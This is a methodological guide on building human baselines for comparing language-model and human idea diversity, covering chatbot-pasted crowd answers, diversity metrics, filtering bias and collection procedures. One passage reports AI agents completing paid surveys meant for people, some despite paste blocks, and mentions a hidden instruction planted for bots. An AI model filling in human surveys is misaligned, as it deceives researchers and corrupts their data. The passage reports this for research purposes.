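Pasted answers can change how a model compares with people without changing the model's own score. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) divide the model's diversity by the diversity of people who worked without AI. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. All three models they tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below 1 on stories, slogans and creative uses.

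Wenger and Kenett's main measure is a rescaled cosine similarity, so the ratio of model to human diversity is the models' mean pairwise distance divided by the humans', 0.459/0.738, or 0.62. If 30% of the human answers had been pasted, the true ratio would be 0.60 with HM equal to HH, or 0.56 with *c* at 1, and the models would be further from human diversity than they appear.

Contamination cannot reverse the ranking if the pasted answers are as varied as the tested model's answers and less varied than the typed ones. The mixture always scores at least the weighted average of its parts, which is above the model's score. The ranking can reverse when the tested model is more varied than the chatbots workers used. Azad and Baten found that a higher temperature, or prompts with a mixture of 32 personalities, could bring a model closer to human diversity. Suppose such a model scores 0.70 and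 the clean human score is 0.738. With 30% of the baseline pasted and *c* at 0.80, the measured human score would be 0.696, and the model would wrongly appear more varied than people.

### Counts of ideas and entropy

Measures that sort answers into distinct ideas respond differently. Suppose ten people would each have typed a different idea, but three of them instead paste answers that share one idea. The number of distinct ideas falls from ten to eight if none of the other seven people typed that idea, and to seven if one of them did.

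A count gives an idea the same weight whether one person or fifty had it. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the answers are spread. If *w*ᵢ is the fraction of answers that contain idea *i*, Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$$

Raising *e* to the power *H* turns entropy into an effective number of ideas, the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses this quantity, also called *Hill-Shannon diversity*, to measure the variety of factual claims in model output. The inverse Simpson index, 1/Σ*w*ᵢ², is also an effective number but gives more weight to common ideas. Normalised entropy divides *H* by its maximum for the number of ideas observed.

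| Measure | Ten typed answers | Seven typed, three pasted |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 10 | 8 |
| Ideas that only one person gave | 10 | 7 |
| Effective number of ideas (Shannon) | 10 | 7.2 |
| Effective number of ideas (inverse Simpson) | 10 | 6.25 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.95 |
| Mean pairwise distance (0 for the same idea, 1 otherwise) | 1 | 0.93 |

The same three pasted answers reduce the inverse Simpson index by more than a third but normalised entropy by only 5%. Normalised entropy falls less because the pasted answers also reduce the number of observed ideas, which lowers the maximum entropy used as the divisor. A study that reports only normalised entropy could miss most of the loss of diversity.

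Normalised entropy can also be calculated over words instead of ideas. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* notes that it measures how evenly people use the observed vocabulary, while lexical diversity and the rate of words that occur only once depend more on the amount of text and the number of rare words. Pasted answers are often longer than typed ones, so they can change those two measures even if they contain the same ideas.

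Counts also depend on the size of the sample. If 30 of 100 answers are pasted from a chatbot, the baseline contains the ideas of 70 people plus whatever the chatbot added, which may be little. Of the 16 suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey who chose a scientist as their dinner guest, 13 named Alan Turing, Leonardo da Vinci or Albert Einstein.

### Losing rare answers

An average over pairs is a poor way to detect the loss of a few unusual answers. In a baseline of 100 answers, each answer belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%. If a worker replaces an answer whose average distance from the others is 0.9 with a pasted one whose average distance is 0.7, the average over all pairs falls by just 0.004, even if the replaced answer was the only one in the baseline with its idea.

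This would matter less if most unusual human answers were bad. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, using college admissions essays, creative uses for objects, and solutions to an interpersonal problem. They scored each human answer by how far it lay outside the common patterns in 120 model answers to the same prompt. An unusual use for a brick might be grinding it up to make dye or playing "extreme Jenga" with a stack of bricks.

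Answers further from the models' patterns did no worse on any of nine outcomes, and did better on five. Essays one standard deviation further from these patterns scored an average of 0.33 standard deviations higher on computer-rated creativity. For creative uses, human raters gave the unusual answers about the same originality scores as the others. When Moon and colleagues compared the brick answers with lists from 66 models, the unusual human answers scored higher on originality. These are correlations, and some ratings were automatic, but they give little support to the idea that pasted answers displace only the worst human ones. A researcher who cares about rare ideas should report how many ideas occurred only once, alongside the average distance.

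### Removing too many answers

Filtering out suspected pasted answers can create the opposite error, making the human baseline look more diverse than people really are. Some answers that workers write themselves are plain, and many people independently have the same obvious idea. A researcher who removes answers because they look generic or resemble other workers' answers will therefore remove ordinary human answers too.

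Suppose 100 people type their own answers. Twenty have the same idea, and the other 80 each have a different one. The baseline contains 81 distinct ideas in 100 answers. A filter that removes the 20 similar answers leaves 80 ideas in 80 answers, so the share of distinct ideas rises from 81% to 100% even though nobody pasted anything.

A higher score after filtering does not prove that the filter worked, because the mixture formula applies to any two groups of answers, including plain and livelier typed answers. Suppose 30% of a baseline consists of plain typed answers that are 0.459 apart on average. Removing them would raise the score exactly as much as removing pasted answers with the same distances, but it would bias the baseline instead of correcting it.

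Researchers rely on such signs. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed model use in their crowdsourced data, 31.8% cited high similarity across workers, 43.2% cited overly fluent or generic answers, and 63.6% cited an AI-like writing style. Of the same 44, 56.8% excluded answers they detected as model-written. Velutharambath and colleagues do not report how many excluded answers for similarity alone.

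The risk is greatest where few answers are pasted. Xu and Malkin's human readers seemed to wrongly suspect typed answers mostly on Prolific and to miss pasted answers mostly on MTurk. Filtering by eye could therefore make a Prolific baseline look too diverse and leave an MTurk baseline looking too uniform.

Excluding answers based on paste logs and keystroke counts is safer, because these measures do not depend directly on the content of the answers. It can still introduce some bias if people who draft their answers elsewhere write differently from everyone else.

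Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after filtering. For a diversity baseline, researchers should report at least the scores before and after exclusions, the exclusion rule, and the number of answers removed. If they use both behavioural and stylistic signs to exclude answers, a separate score for each is more informative, because a large rise that appears only after stylistic exclusions may come from the filter itself. When counting ideas, researchers should compare samples of equal size by repeatedly drawing the same number of answers from the full and filtered baselines.

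A researcher can also run the same filter on answers to a similar task collected before ChatGPT's release. Any rise in the diversity score of those answers comes from removing typed answers. If the filter raises the old score by 0.03 and the new one by 0.04, most of the rise in the new score probably also comes from removing typed answers, not pasted ones.

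## Deciding whether AI-assisted writing belongs in a human baseline

Before correcting or filtering a baseline, a researcher has to decide what it should represent. An unaided baseline shows what people write without a language model, while a present-day baseline shows what they write with their usual tools, which for many people now include a chatbot. An AI-assisted answer, where a model helped to word a person's own idea, is a flaw in an unaided baseline but ordinary data in a present-day one.

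### The case for each baseline

Most diversity comparisons test whether a model's answers cover the range of ideas that people have, so they need a baseline written without AI help. If some of the human answers contain model text, the model could seem to catch up with people just because more people had started using chatbots.

Some studies need text that people wrote without a language model. The 2019 study whose summaries helped to train the e5 classifier looked at how information gets lost as a message passes from person to person. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* points out that the study could not have answered that question with model-written summaries. Velutharambath and colleagues advise restricting model use when a study measures attitudes, behaviour or personal experience, or when variation between people matters to the research question. That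 last condition covers diversity baselines, since their purpose is to measure this variation.

The case for a present-day baseline is strongest when the comparison informs a practical choice. For example, a company thinking of replacing its freelance slogan writers with a model wants to know how varied the slogans it buys now are. If the freelancers already use chatbots, a baseline of unaided slogans would overstate how much variety the company stands to lose. A ban on tools can also drive away people who rely on them, such as dyslexic writers and people working in a second language, whose answers may differ from everyone else's.

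A crowdsourced sample with an unknown number of answers pasted from chatbots is a poor substitute for a baseline of present-day writing. Someone hurrying through a $1.25 survey probably uses a chatbot differently from a copywriter writing for a client. A researcher who wants to know what people write with their usual tools should recruit people who do the kind of writing under study and openly allow the tools. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which tool each person used, what kind of help it gave and how much they relied on it.

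| Research question | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Does a model express as wide a range of opinions as people hold? | Unaided |
| Can model answers stand in for survey participants? | Unaided |
| Would a company get less varied slogans from a model than from its current writers? | Present-day, from similar writers |
| Does access to a chatbot make people's stories more alike? | Both, with writers assigned at random |
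| Has unaided writing become more uniform since 2022? | Unaided, from before and after |

### What researchers consider acceptable

Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when, if ever, crowd workers could acceptably use language models, and sorted 120 answers by theme. In 11.7% of answers, researchers said that model use is never acceptable, often because anyone satisfied with model text can get it directly from a model. In 50.8%, they named cases where partial use might be acceptable, and in 33.3%, they named studies where unrestricted use is appropriate. An answer could count under more than one theme.

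Of the 40 answers behind the last figure, 32 referred to studies of model use itself, where a ban would defeat the purpose, so the figure doesn't show that a third of researchers would accept pasted answers in a human baseline. The 50.8% also covers very different cases. Editing or polishing grammar was the most common, with 22 answers, followed by a mixed group of tasks such as web searches. Ten answers named factual tasks, and six named help for people such as non-native speakers. Only four argued for a present-day baseline because models are now part of how people get everyday tasks done.

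The question invited exceptions and did not mention diversity, so the answers are weak evidence of how many researchers would allow polished text in a diversity baseline. Researchers who worry about the problem may also have been more likely to take the survey. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

### From spelling to grammar

Even a baseline of unaided writing needs a rule about minor tools. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker is "synthetic". They warn against equating model use with cheating and expect the line between human and synthetic text to blur as models become part of everyday writing tools.

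Ordinary spellcheckers are easy to accept. People used them long before 2022, so both old and new baselines include their effects. They can slightly lower diversity measured by word overlap, because two people who misspelled "scratching" differently end up with the same word, but they don't change either person's ideas.

A language model asked to correct grammar can change much more than the grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students wrote in 2021, with the students' own revisions. In embedding space, the students' revisions moved the essays a little and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make only minimal edits or fix the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the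 models still cut the number of pronouns by 31–56%.

One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to edit the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". All the essays were about one topic, so the size of the effect may differ for other prompts. But a worker who truthfully reports using a chatbot "only for grammar" may still have submitted a different opinion from the one they typed.

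### Whether the model supplied the idea or the wording

The best evidence on different kinds of help comes from *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026). In March 2026, Dong and Yakura asked 644 Prolific participants, both native and non-native English speakers, for metaphors about four experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. Each answer had the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

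Dong and Yakura randomly assigned participants to three conditions. One group wrote without AI, and the survey ended the session of anyone who switched browser tabs twice. The second group first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. In the third condition, called "refinement", participants wrote their own metaphor and then saw five suggested explanations for it.

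The measure of diversity was the cosine similarity between each metaphor's embedding and the average embedding of all the other metaphors for the same experience and condition. Higher similarity means less diversity.

| Writers | No AI | Model suggested metaphors | Model suggested explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

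Suggested metaphors made the group's metaphors more alike, well beyond what chance would explain. Squaring these similarities gives roughly the average similarity between pairs, so the mean pairwise distance fell from about 0.83 to 0.79, or 5%. This drop is much smaller than the 29% gap between typed and suspected pasted opinions in Xu and Malkin's survey, perhaps because writers were free to ignore the suggestions.

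Suggested explanations did not significantly affect the metaphors. For native speakers, the estimated rise in similarity was 0.007 (95% interval −0.013 to 0.027). The upper end is about three quarters of the 0.036 rise from suggested metaphors, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate loss of diversity.

A more important limitation is that people in the refinement condition wrote their metaphors before the model offered any help, so it never changed them. When Dong and Yakura embedded the metaphors together with their explanations, refinement raised similarity among native speakers by 0.046 and suggested metaphors raised it by 0.028, which was not a significant difference. They conclude that refinement keeps ideas diverse but makes their expression more alike. The experiment supports this for ideas that people write down first, but it doesn't show what happens when someone asks a model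 to reword the idea itself.

Whether an AI-assisted answer distorts a baseline depends partly on how the researcher measures diversity. A researcher who counts distinct ideas can probably keep an answer whose idea came from the worker. But embeddings of whole answers also reflect wording, so a model's phrasing can lower the diversity score as much as its ideas would, even when every idea is the worker's own.

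AI assistance with translation may preserve diversity. In the two AI conditions, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers chose to work with the model in their own language and submit an English translation. Their metaphors were the most diverse, with an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who worked in English and 0.442 for native speakers. Because participants chose which language to use, the translators may have differed in other ways. Still, a rule that excludes all text worded by a model would remove these answers, which were at least as varied as the rest.

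Other studies have also found less diversity when writers take ideas or text from a model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that short stories varied less when their writers had received story ideas from a model. Abdulhai and colleagues let 55 Prolific participants use a chatbot however they liked for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The 28 who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays that varied about as much as those of a control group without access. Heavy users' essays closely resembled one another and were 69% more likely to take a neutral position. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with weaker opinions may simply have used it more.

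de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of people creating with AI and found a small but significant loss of diversity. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts it at about a third of a standard deviation. In most research of this kind, a person does the work and a model assists. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied where a person contributes to a process that a model mostly runs. Much less is known, then, about the worker who types five words and asks for a paragraph.

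The choice of baseline may affect the size of a gap more than its direction. Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors in the character of each participant, and the models stayed less diverse than both the assisted and the unaided writers. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the most varied set of the three, but it scored 0.102 higher on similarity than the metaphors of people who had received ideas from GPT-4o. Against the unaided writers, the gap was about 0.15. Having Claude write in participants' own languages and then translate narrowed the gap with the assisted writers to 0.071. Raising the temperature of the other two models left a gap of about 0.04, which shrank further only when one of them began to produce gibberish.

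### Whether unaided writing is changing

A human baseline collected today may differ from one collected in 2019 even if no writer used a chatbot for either. People now read a lot of model-written text and may pick up its style.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements that 372,793 college applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within each essay and between applicants. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that the essays came from four US universities. Another version, with over 160,000 essays, describes checks that ruled out existing trends and pandemic effects as explanations.

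This is good evidence that the essays people submit have changed, but weak evidence that unaided writing has, because many applicants presumably used a chatbot. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas, so applicants' own use of AI could account for the whole shift.

Experiments that take the chatbot away test more directly whether earlier help affects people's unaided work. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, people received seven ideas from GPT-4o, seven brainstorming strategies from GPT-4o, or no help while listing creative uses for three objects. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help. Earlier help did not make people more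 original, and those who had received strategies gave less diverse ideas.

That effect lasted for minutes, and it may have little to do with AI. The strategies all followed SCAMPER, an established brainstorming technique, and people who had just learned it from a teacher might also have had similar ideas.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and the others worked alone. Before the experiment, answers were about equally similar within each group (0.35 and 0.36). Thirty days after the experiment ended, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT, the average similarity was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 among the others.

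The difference is statistically significant, but each student's answers enter many comparisons, so the data contain less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The gap also grew from 0.33 on the first day without ChatGPT to 0.36 after 30 days, although one would expect a lasting habit to fade. The two tests used different objects, which might explain the increase. Some former users may also have gone back to ChatGPT for the 30-day test, since it was part of a follow-up survey.

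de Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence across several such studies. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they call this evidence preliminary, because few studies tested people after they had stopped using AI.

Claims about society as a whole go beyond what these experiments show. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work reporting that people have begun to use model-like wording in speech, where they cannot paste a model's output, although they can still read from a model-written script. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes an opinion paper arguing that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. The paper's broadest claim, that people now think more alike, remains a conjecture.

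### What an archive baseline represents

An archive baseline consists of human answers collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It contains almost no chatbot text, but it also misses later changes in people's answers that have nothing to do with AI. For example, people asked in 2019 for creative uses of a face mask had not yet experienced wearing one during the pandemic.

If a new baseline scores lower than an archive baseline, the scores alone cannot show why. In one version of the earlier worked example, a 30% share of pasted answers lowered the score from 0.738 to 0.713, but a change in how people write unaided could produce the same drop.

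A third set of answers, written today under supervision and without AI, would help separate the two explanations. Suppose the archive scores 0.738, the supervised answers 0.730 and an ordinary new baseline 0.713. If the same kinds of people answered the same prompt each time, at most 0.008 of the drop would come from a change in unaided writing or in the world, and the other 0.017 would probably come from chatbot use. Supervision can affect what people write, so this comparison would be approximate.

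An archive baseline is enough to support a claim that a model is less varied than people were before chatbots. Extending that claim to people today assumes that unaided writing is still about as diverse. The assumption is reasonable for now, because the evidence of lasting change comes from small or short experiments, but it becomes less safe as the archive ages. Researchers who use an archive baseline should therefore state when people wrote the answers and limit the claim to that period, unless newer unaided answers give a similar diversity score.

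## Collecting human answers with little or no model text

Researchers who need a human baseline written without chatbots can ask crowd workers not to use them and can make them harder to use. They can also get answers from other sources, such as a supervised session or an archive.

### Requests and hurdles in 2023

In Study 2 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 720 Prolific workers summarised medical abstracts on 23 July 2023. Each worker was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, with about 80 workers in each. The conditions combined three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle.

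A third of the workers received no request about AI. Another third read an indirect request, which said the researchers wanted the "best human generated responses possible" and asked workers to use their own words. The rest read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring for them. Some workers in each group saw the abstract as text, some saw it as an image they could not copy from, and some worked on a page that disabled copying and pasting. The table shows the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in each condition.

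| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The 95% intervals extend roughly four to seven points either side of each figure, so the drop from 27.6% to 24.0% with a direct request alone could be due to chance. Averaging across whole rows and columns gives clearer results. Estimated use was about six points lower with a direct request than with none, eight points lower with an image than with ordinary text, and seven points lower with pasting disabled. These three differences were statistically significant, but the two-point drop with an indirect request was not. The direct request included a threat of monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether workers responded to the request or the threat.

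Combining a direct request with an image reduced estimated use by 42%, from 27.6% to 15.9%. The real reduction may have been larger, because some of the remaining 15.9% could be false positives. Applying the correction that lowered the Study 1 estimate to about 28% would change these figures to roughly 21% and 8%, a reduction of more than 60%.

Hurdles may have worked by removing the reward for using a chatbot. In the conditions with a hurdle, workers who used a chatbot did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

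The result for images is now mostly out of date. In July 2023, most workers who wanted ChatGPT to summarise an image of text would have had to retype about 400 words or extract them with another program. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to read images while the researchers were still writing their article, so a worker can now upload a screenshot. Screenshots also get around a ban on copying, and Rilla and colleagues found that some browser plug-ins can enter text without triggering a ban on pasting. Images would have done little to protect most diversity studies anyway, because prompts such as "name a use for a fork" are short enough to type into a chatbot in a few seconds.

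### What prevention costs

The direct request also changed what people wrote without a chatbot. Keyword retention is the share of an abstract's essential terms that a summary keeps. Among summaries that the classifier labelled human, the request lowered it by 6.2% (p = 0.009). The published article gives a drop of 5.8% for all summaries. These figures are probably percentage points, like the experiment's other effects. If so, the loss is considerable, because human summaries kept only about 31% of the terms on average. The researchers suspect that workers told not to use AI became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract.

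Lost keywords matter less for a diversity baseline than for a study that needs accurate summaries. But Rilla and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are looking for AI may avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot's. If workers also avoided obvious ideas for that reason, a request could make a baseline more varied than ordinary unaided writing.

Disabling paste removes one of the best signs of chatbot use. One of the experiment's strict behavioural checks relied on ChatGPT's extra line breaks, which could not appear on a page that blocked pasting. Among workers who were not asked to avoid chatbots, the strict checks flagged 10.9% with no hurdle and 1.2% with pasting disabled. The classifier, which did not need paste data, showed a much smaller drop, from 27.6% to 24.1%. Part of the drop in the behavioural checks therefore probably came from missing chatbot use that still occurred.

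Forbidding chatbots may also make workers less willing to admit using them. Where there was no hurdle, a direct request not to use them lowered the share who admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, although the classifier's estimate barely fell. But with pasting disabled, more workers admitted use after a direct request (9.1%) than without one (4.9%). Each percentage comes from only about 80 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

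### Newer tests on MTurk and Prolific

In 2025, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 MTurk workers who took their drone survey. After manually reviewing each submission, they suspected at least 27.5% of these workers of using a chatbot. They suspected 83.7% of the workers who could paste, but they relied mainly on paste logs for that group, so the two figures are not comparable. When Xu and Malkin asked both groups whether they had used AI, 38.8% of those who could paste said yes, compared with 31.4% of those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

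Some workers may have bypassed the block by switching off the page's scripts. Seven of the 51 submissions had no keystroke data, which had never happened in the other versions of the survey. Another sign of chatbot use was one worker's 72-word answer to the question about a dinner guest. The worker chose the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace and wrote of "brilliant insights and poetic curiosity".

Xu and Malkin also classed 29.4% of the submissions as low quality. In these, workers answered open-ended questions with "yes" or "no", or with something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Such answers can lower a diversity score if many people write the same word, or raise it, because irrelevant phrases could be more varied than real opinions. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting for now, though they think disabling it might work better on other platforms.

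In a test of a gentler measure, 50 people taking a survey on Prolific first read a page explaining that the researchers wanted real people's opinions in their own words, and were asked to agree not to use AI. Xu and Malkin's rules flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 who took the same survey without the request.

This difference could easily be due to chance. If the request had no effect and four of the 100 participants were going to be flagged anyway, all four would end up in the same group about 12% of the time. Xu and Malkin report a p-value of 0.970 because they corrected for the many comparisons in their study. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A researcher would need roughly 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a request that cut chatbot use from 8% to 4%.

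A direct request not to use AI is still worth including, because it is easy to add and lowered chatbot use in the larger 2023 experiment. It can also deter agents. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed the basic survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey 21 times and the version with the request seven times, and in those seven it chose the option saying that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Disabling paste stopped Perplexity's agent, while Claude still finished 18 of 30 surveys. Newer agents, or agents with more elaborate instructions, may behave differently.

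Combining several measures does not guarantee a clean baseline either. In their main study, Rilla and colleagues added a hidden instruction for software to the bot checks and the block on pasting, but a few participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

Most researchers who noticed model text in their crowdsourced data had tried to prevent it. Of the 44 who reported this to Velutharambath and colleagues, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of those 31 had warned workers against using language models, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. The figures leave out researchers whose precautions worked, so they don't show that precautions fail.

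### Choosing a source of human answers

Other sources of human answers offer more protection against model text, but usually represent a narrower group of people or an earlier period.

| Source | Model text | Whom the answers represent | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, with a request and logging | Some, at an uncertain rate | Adults who use the platform | Low |
| Supervised sessions in person | Almost none | People who can attend, often students | High |
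| Live video calls | Little | People with suitable equipment who accept being watched | High |
| A small group the researcher knows | Little, if the researcher can trust them | A few people who may be alike | Moderate |
| The researchers themselves | Little, if they follow their own rules | Colleagues who know the study's purpose | Low |
| An archive from before ChatGPT | Almost none | People who answered at that time | Low |

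Model text may be rarer in ordinary crowd work than the single-task estimates suggest. In the histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, workers had used ChatGPT for only 1.00% of 712,930 Prolific submissions. That figure covers every kind of study and omits other chatbots, so the rate for open-ended tasks could be much higher. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.40%.

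A researcher running a single study cannot tell who such workers are. A researcher who runs many studies could invite back workers whose earlier logs showed no sign of chatbot use, though the same people should not answer the same prompt twice. Excluding everyone who often uses ChatGPT would be simpler, but it would change the sample. In the 2023 experiment, for example, younger workers were more likely to use a chatbot, so excluding frequent users could leave an older group.

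Supervised sessions give the strongest assurance that answers contain no model text. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with 81 psychology students who had listed unusual uses for a shoe and a fork. Each student sat at an empty desk with the object's name printed on a sheet of paper. The students answered aloud for three minutes per object, so they had no text box to paste into, and a researcher recorded their answers for later transcription.

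The weakness of this baseline is that the students' answers may be less varied than those of the general public. Their average age was 20, 69 of the 81 were women, and all studied psychology. The researchers also think psychology students may have been more motivated than other people. The time limit affected only the students. ChatGPT produced 43.8 ideas on average, compared with 12.2 for the less original half of the students and 19.1 for the other half. Comparing whole lists from a study like this would therefore mean comparing texts of very different lengths.

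Live video sessions can reach people who live elsewhere, but they take a lot of staff time, and people may answer differently when someone is watching. Rilla and colleagues also suggest collecting spoken answers through the participant's browser, which can convert speech to text without the researcher storing a recording. This costs less than a live session and is harder to automate than typing, though an unsupervised participant could read a chatbot's answer aloud.

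Some researchers avoid crowd platforms by working with people they know. One respondent in Velutharambath and colleagues' study prefers a small in-house group whose answers can be checked at random. Members of such a group can understand why unaided answers matter, but they may share a background, and a few people cannot show how much a large population varies. Asking each member for many answers to one prompt doesn't solve this problem, because the results partly reflect variation within a person instead of differences between people.

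For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues used their own eight answers to each prompt as the human baseline. When asked to name a grey filly living in the mountains, the eight researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. GPT-4o, sampled five times, answered "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist" three times, "Luna Cascade" once and "Luna Mist" once. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the researchers named eight different cars (one of them a 2025 model), while GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota all five times.

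Zhang and colleagues reasonably call these answers an approximate lower bound on human diversity, since all eight people came from one institution. But the answers might also be too varied, because the eight knew that the benchmark was about diversity, which may have encouraged unusual answers such as Greg. With only eight answers per prompt, one person's odd choice also affects seven of the 28 pairs.

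If the eight colleagues' answers are a lower bound on human diversity, a model that varies less than they do presumably varies less than people in general, but a model that matches them may still vary less than a broader group. Zhang and colleagues found that three models roughly matched the eight people when the models could see their own earlier answers and were repeatedly asked for a different one. That doesn't establish that the models matched the diversity of people in general.

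Archives are cheap and can contain answers from many people. Azad and Baten took 87 stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of Reddit stories that researchers published in 2018, and 3,047 uses for everyday objects from an existing dataset of 109 people's ideas. They also collected 659 smartphone slogans themselves, from 95 people. Researchers can also use an archive to check newly collected answers, as Wenger and Kenett did.

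One problem with archives is that a model may have been trained on them. Domanti and colleagues note that this is possible for answers to the creative-uses test, because so many studies have used it. A model that had memorised many people's answers could reproduce some of their variety and look more diverse than it would on a new prompt. But it might have learned mainly the most common answers, or it might not repeat answers it saw in training. A researcher can look for such an effect by testing the model on new prompts of the same kind, ideally with a small set of new human answers for comparison.

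An archive dates from an earlier time and may also come from an unusual group of people. Those who post stories on Reddit, for example, choose to write them, often for pleasure, and may differ from paid workers.

A third problem arises when the people in the archive and the model answered different prompts. If people were asked for any short horror story and the model for one about a haunted house, the model's stories would be more alike partly because its prompt was narrower. Azad and Baten gave the models matching task instructions and compared equal numbers of human and model answers. They also calculated diversity separately for each prompt before averaging, so that differences between a horror story and a story about a failed parachute didn't count as diversity. Matching the prompts requires the archive's original instructions, including any length limit or encouragement to be creative,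 and an archive without those instructions is a weak baseline.

### A procedure for collecting a baseline

1. Choose the source that fits the claim. A supervised session is the safest basis for a claim about how people write today without AI. If that would make the sample too small, collect most answers online and a smaller supervised set from similar people. Use the same prompts, length limits and number of answers per person in both sets, and give the model the same task. Short, engaging tasks may reduce the temptation to use a chatbot, according to many of Velutharambath and colleagues' respondents. Avoid MTurk if possible.

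2. Ask people directly not to use chatbots, on a separate page before the first prompt, and explain why. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) told participants that the researchers wanted their perspective and not a model's, and that anyone unsure of an answer could explain why. State whether spelling and grammar tools are allowed. Xu and Malkin's request, for example, ruled out the writing assistant Grammarly as well as ChatGPT. Both studies let participants decline to promise. Pay those who decline and keep their answers separate, so that they have no reason to lie.

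3. Log keystrokes, pastes and tab switches for each question, and describe this in the consent form. Leave pasting enabled. If the study has to block it, record the attempts. Treat missing keystroke data as a reason to look more closely at a submission. A pasted passage may contain private text, so decide beforehand whether to store the words or only their number. Storing only the number protects privacy but loses traces such as "Ask ChatGPT".

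4. After the last prompt, ask whether the participant used a language model, and promise that the answer will not affect payment. The 2023 experiment extended this promise to workers who had been told that the researchers were monitoring AI use. Ask about each answer separately, and whether the model supplied the idea, the wording or both. Use the replies alongside the logs.

5. Fix the exclusion rules before reading the answers, and preferably register them publicly. Specify how much pasted text leads to exclusion, how to treat AI-assisted answers and missing logs, and what counts as off-topic. Test the rules on people whom a researcher has watched typing their own answers. Rilla and colleagues' general checklist includes looking for high similarity between submissions, but a diversity baseline should not use similarity as a reason for exclusion. Apply the rule about off-topic answers to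 the model's output as well.

6. Report the source, collection dates, pay, admission rules and exact wording of the request. Give the number of people who declined to promise, admitted using a model or were flagged by each rule, along with the diversity score with and without exclusions. Where consent allows, publish the answers with their flags, so that other researchers can apply different rules.

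## Checking published comparisons of human and model diversity

Readers of a published comparison can't log the participants' keystrokes, but the paper often contains enough detail to judge whether the human answers are likely to include model text, and whether that would strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

### What to ask of a comparison

1. Who were the people? A human baseline supports claims about people like those in it. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, an article about Wenger and Kenett's study, quotes Wenger as saying that "LLMs are less creative as a population than humans". The people in that study were 102 Prolific workers who were fluent in English, and only 5% of them were 55 or older.

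2. When and how did they answer? Model text is unlikely in answers from before November 2022 or from a supervised room. For any other answers, look for the platform and the collection date. The publication date is a poor substitute, because a paper from 2026 may use answers from 2018.

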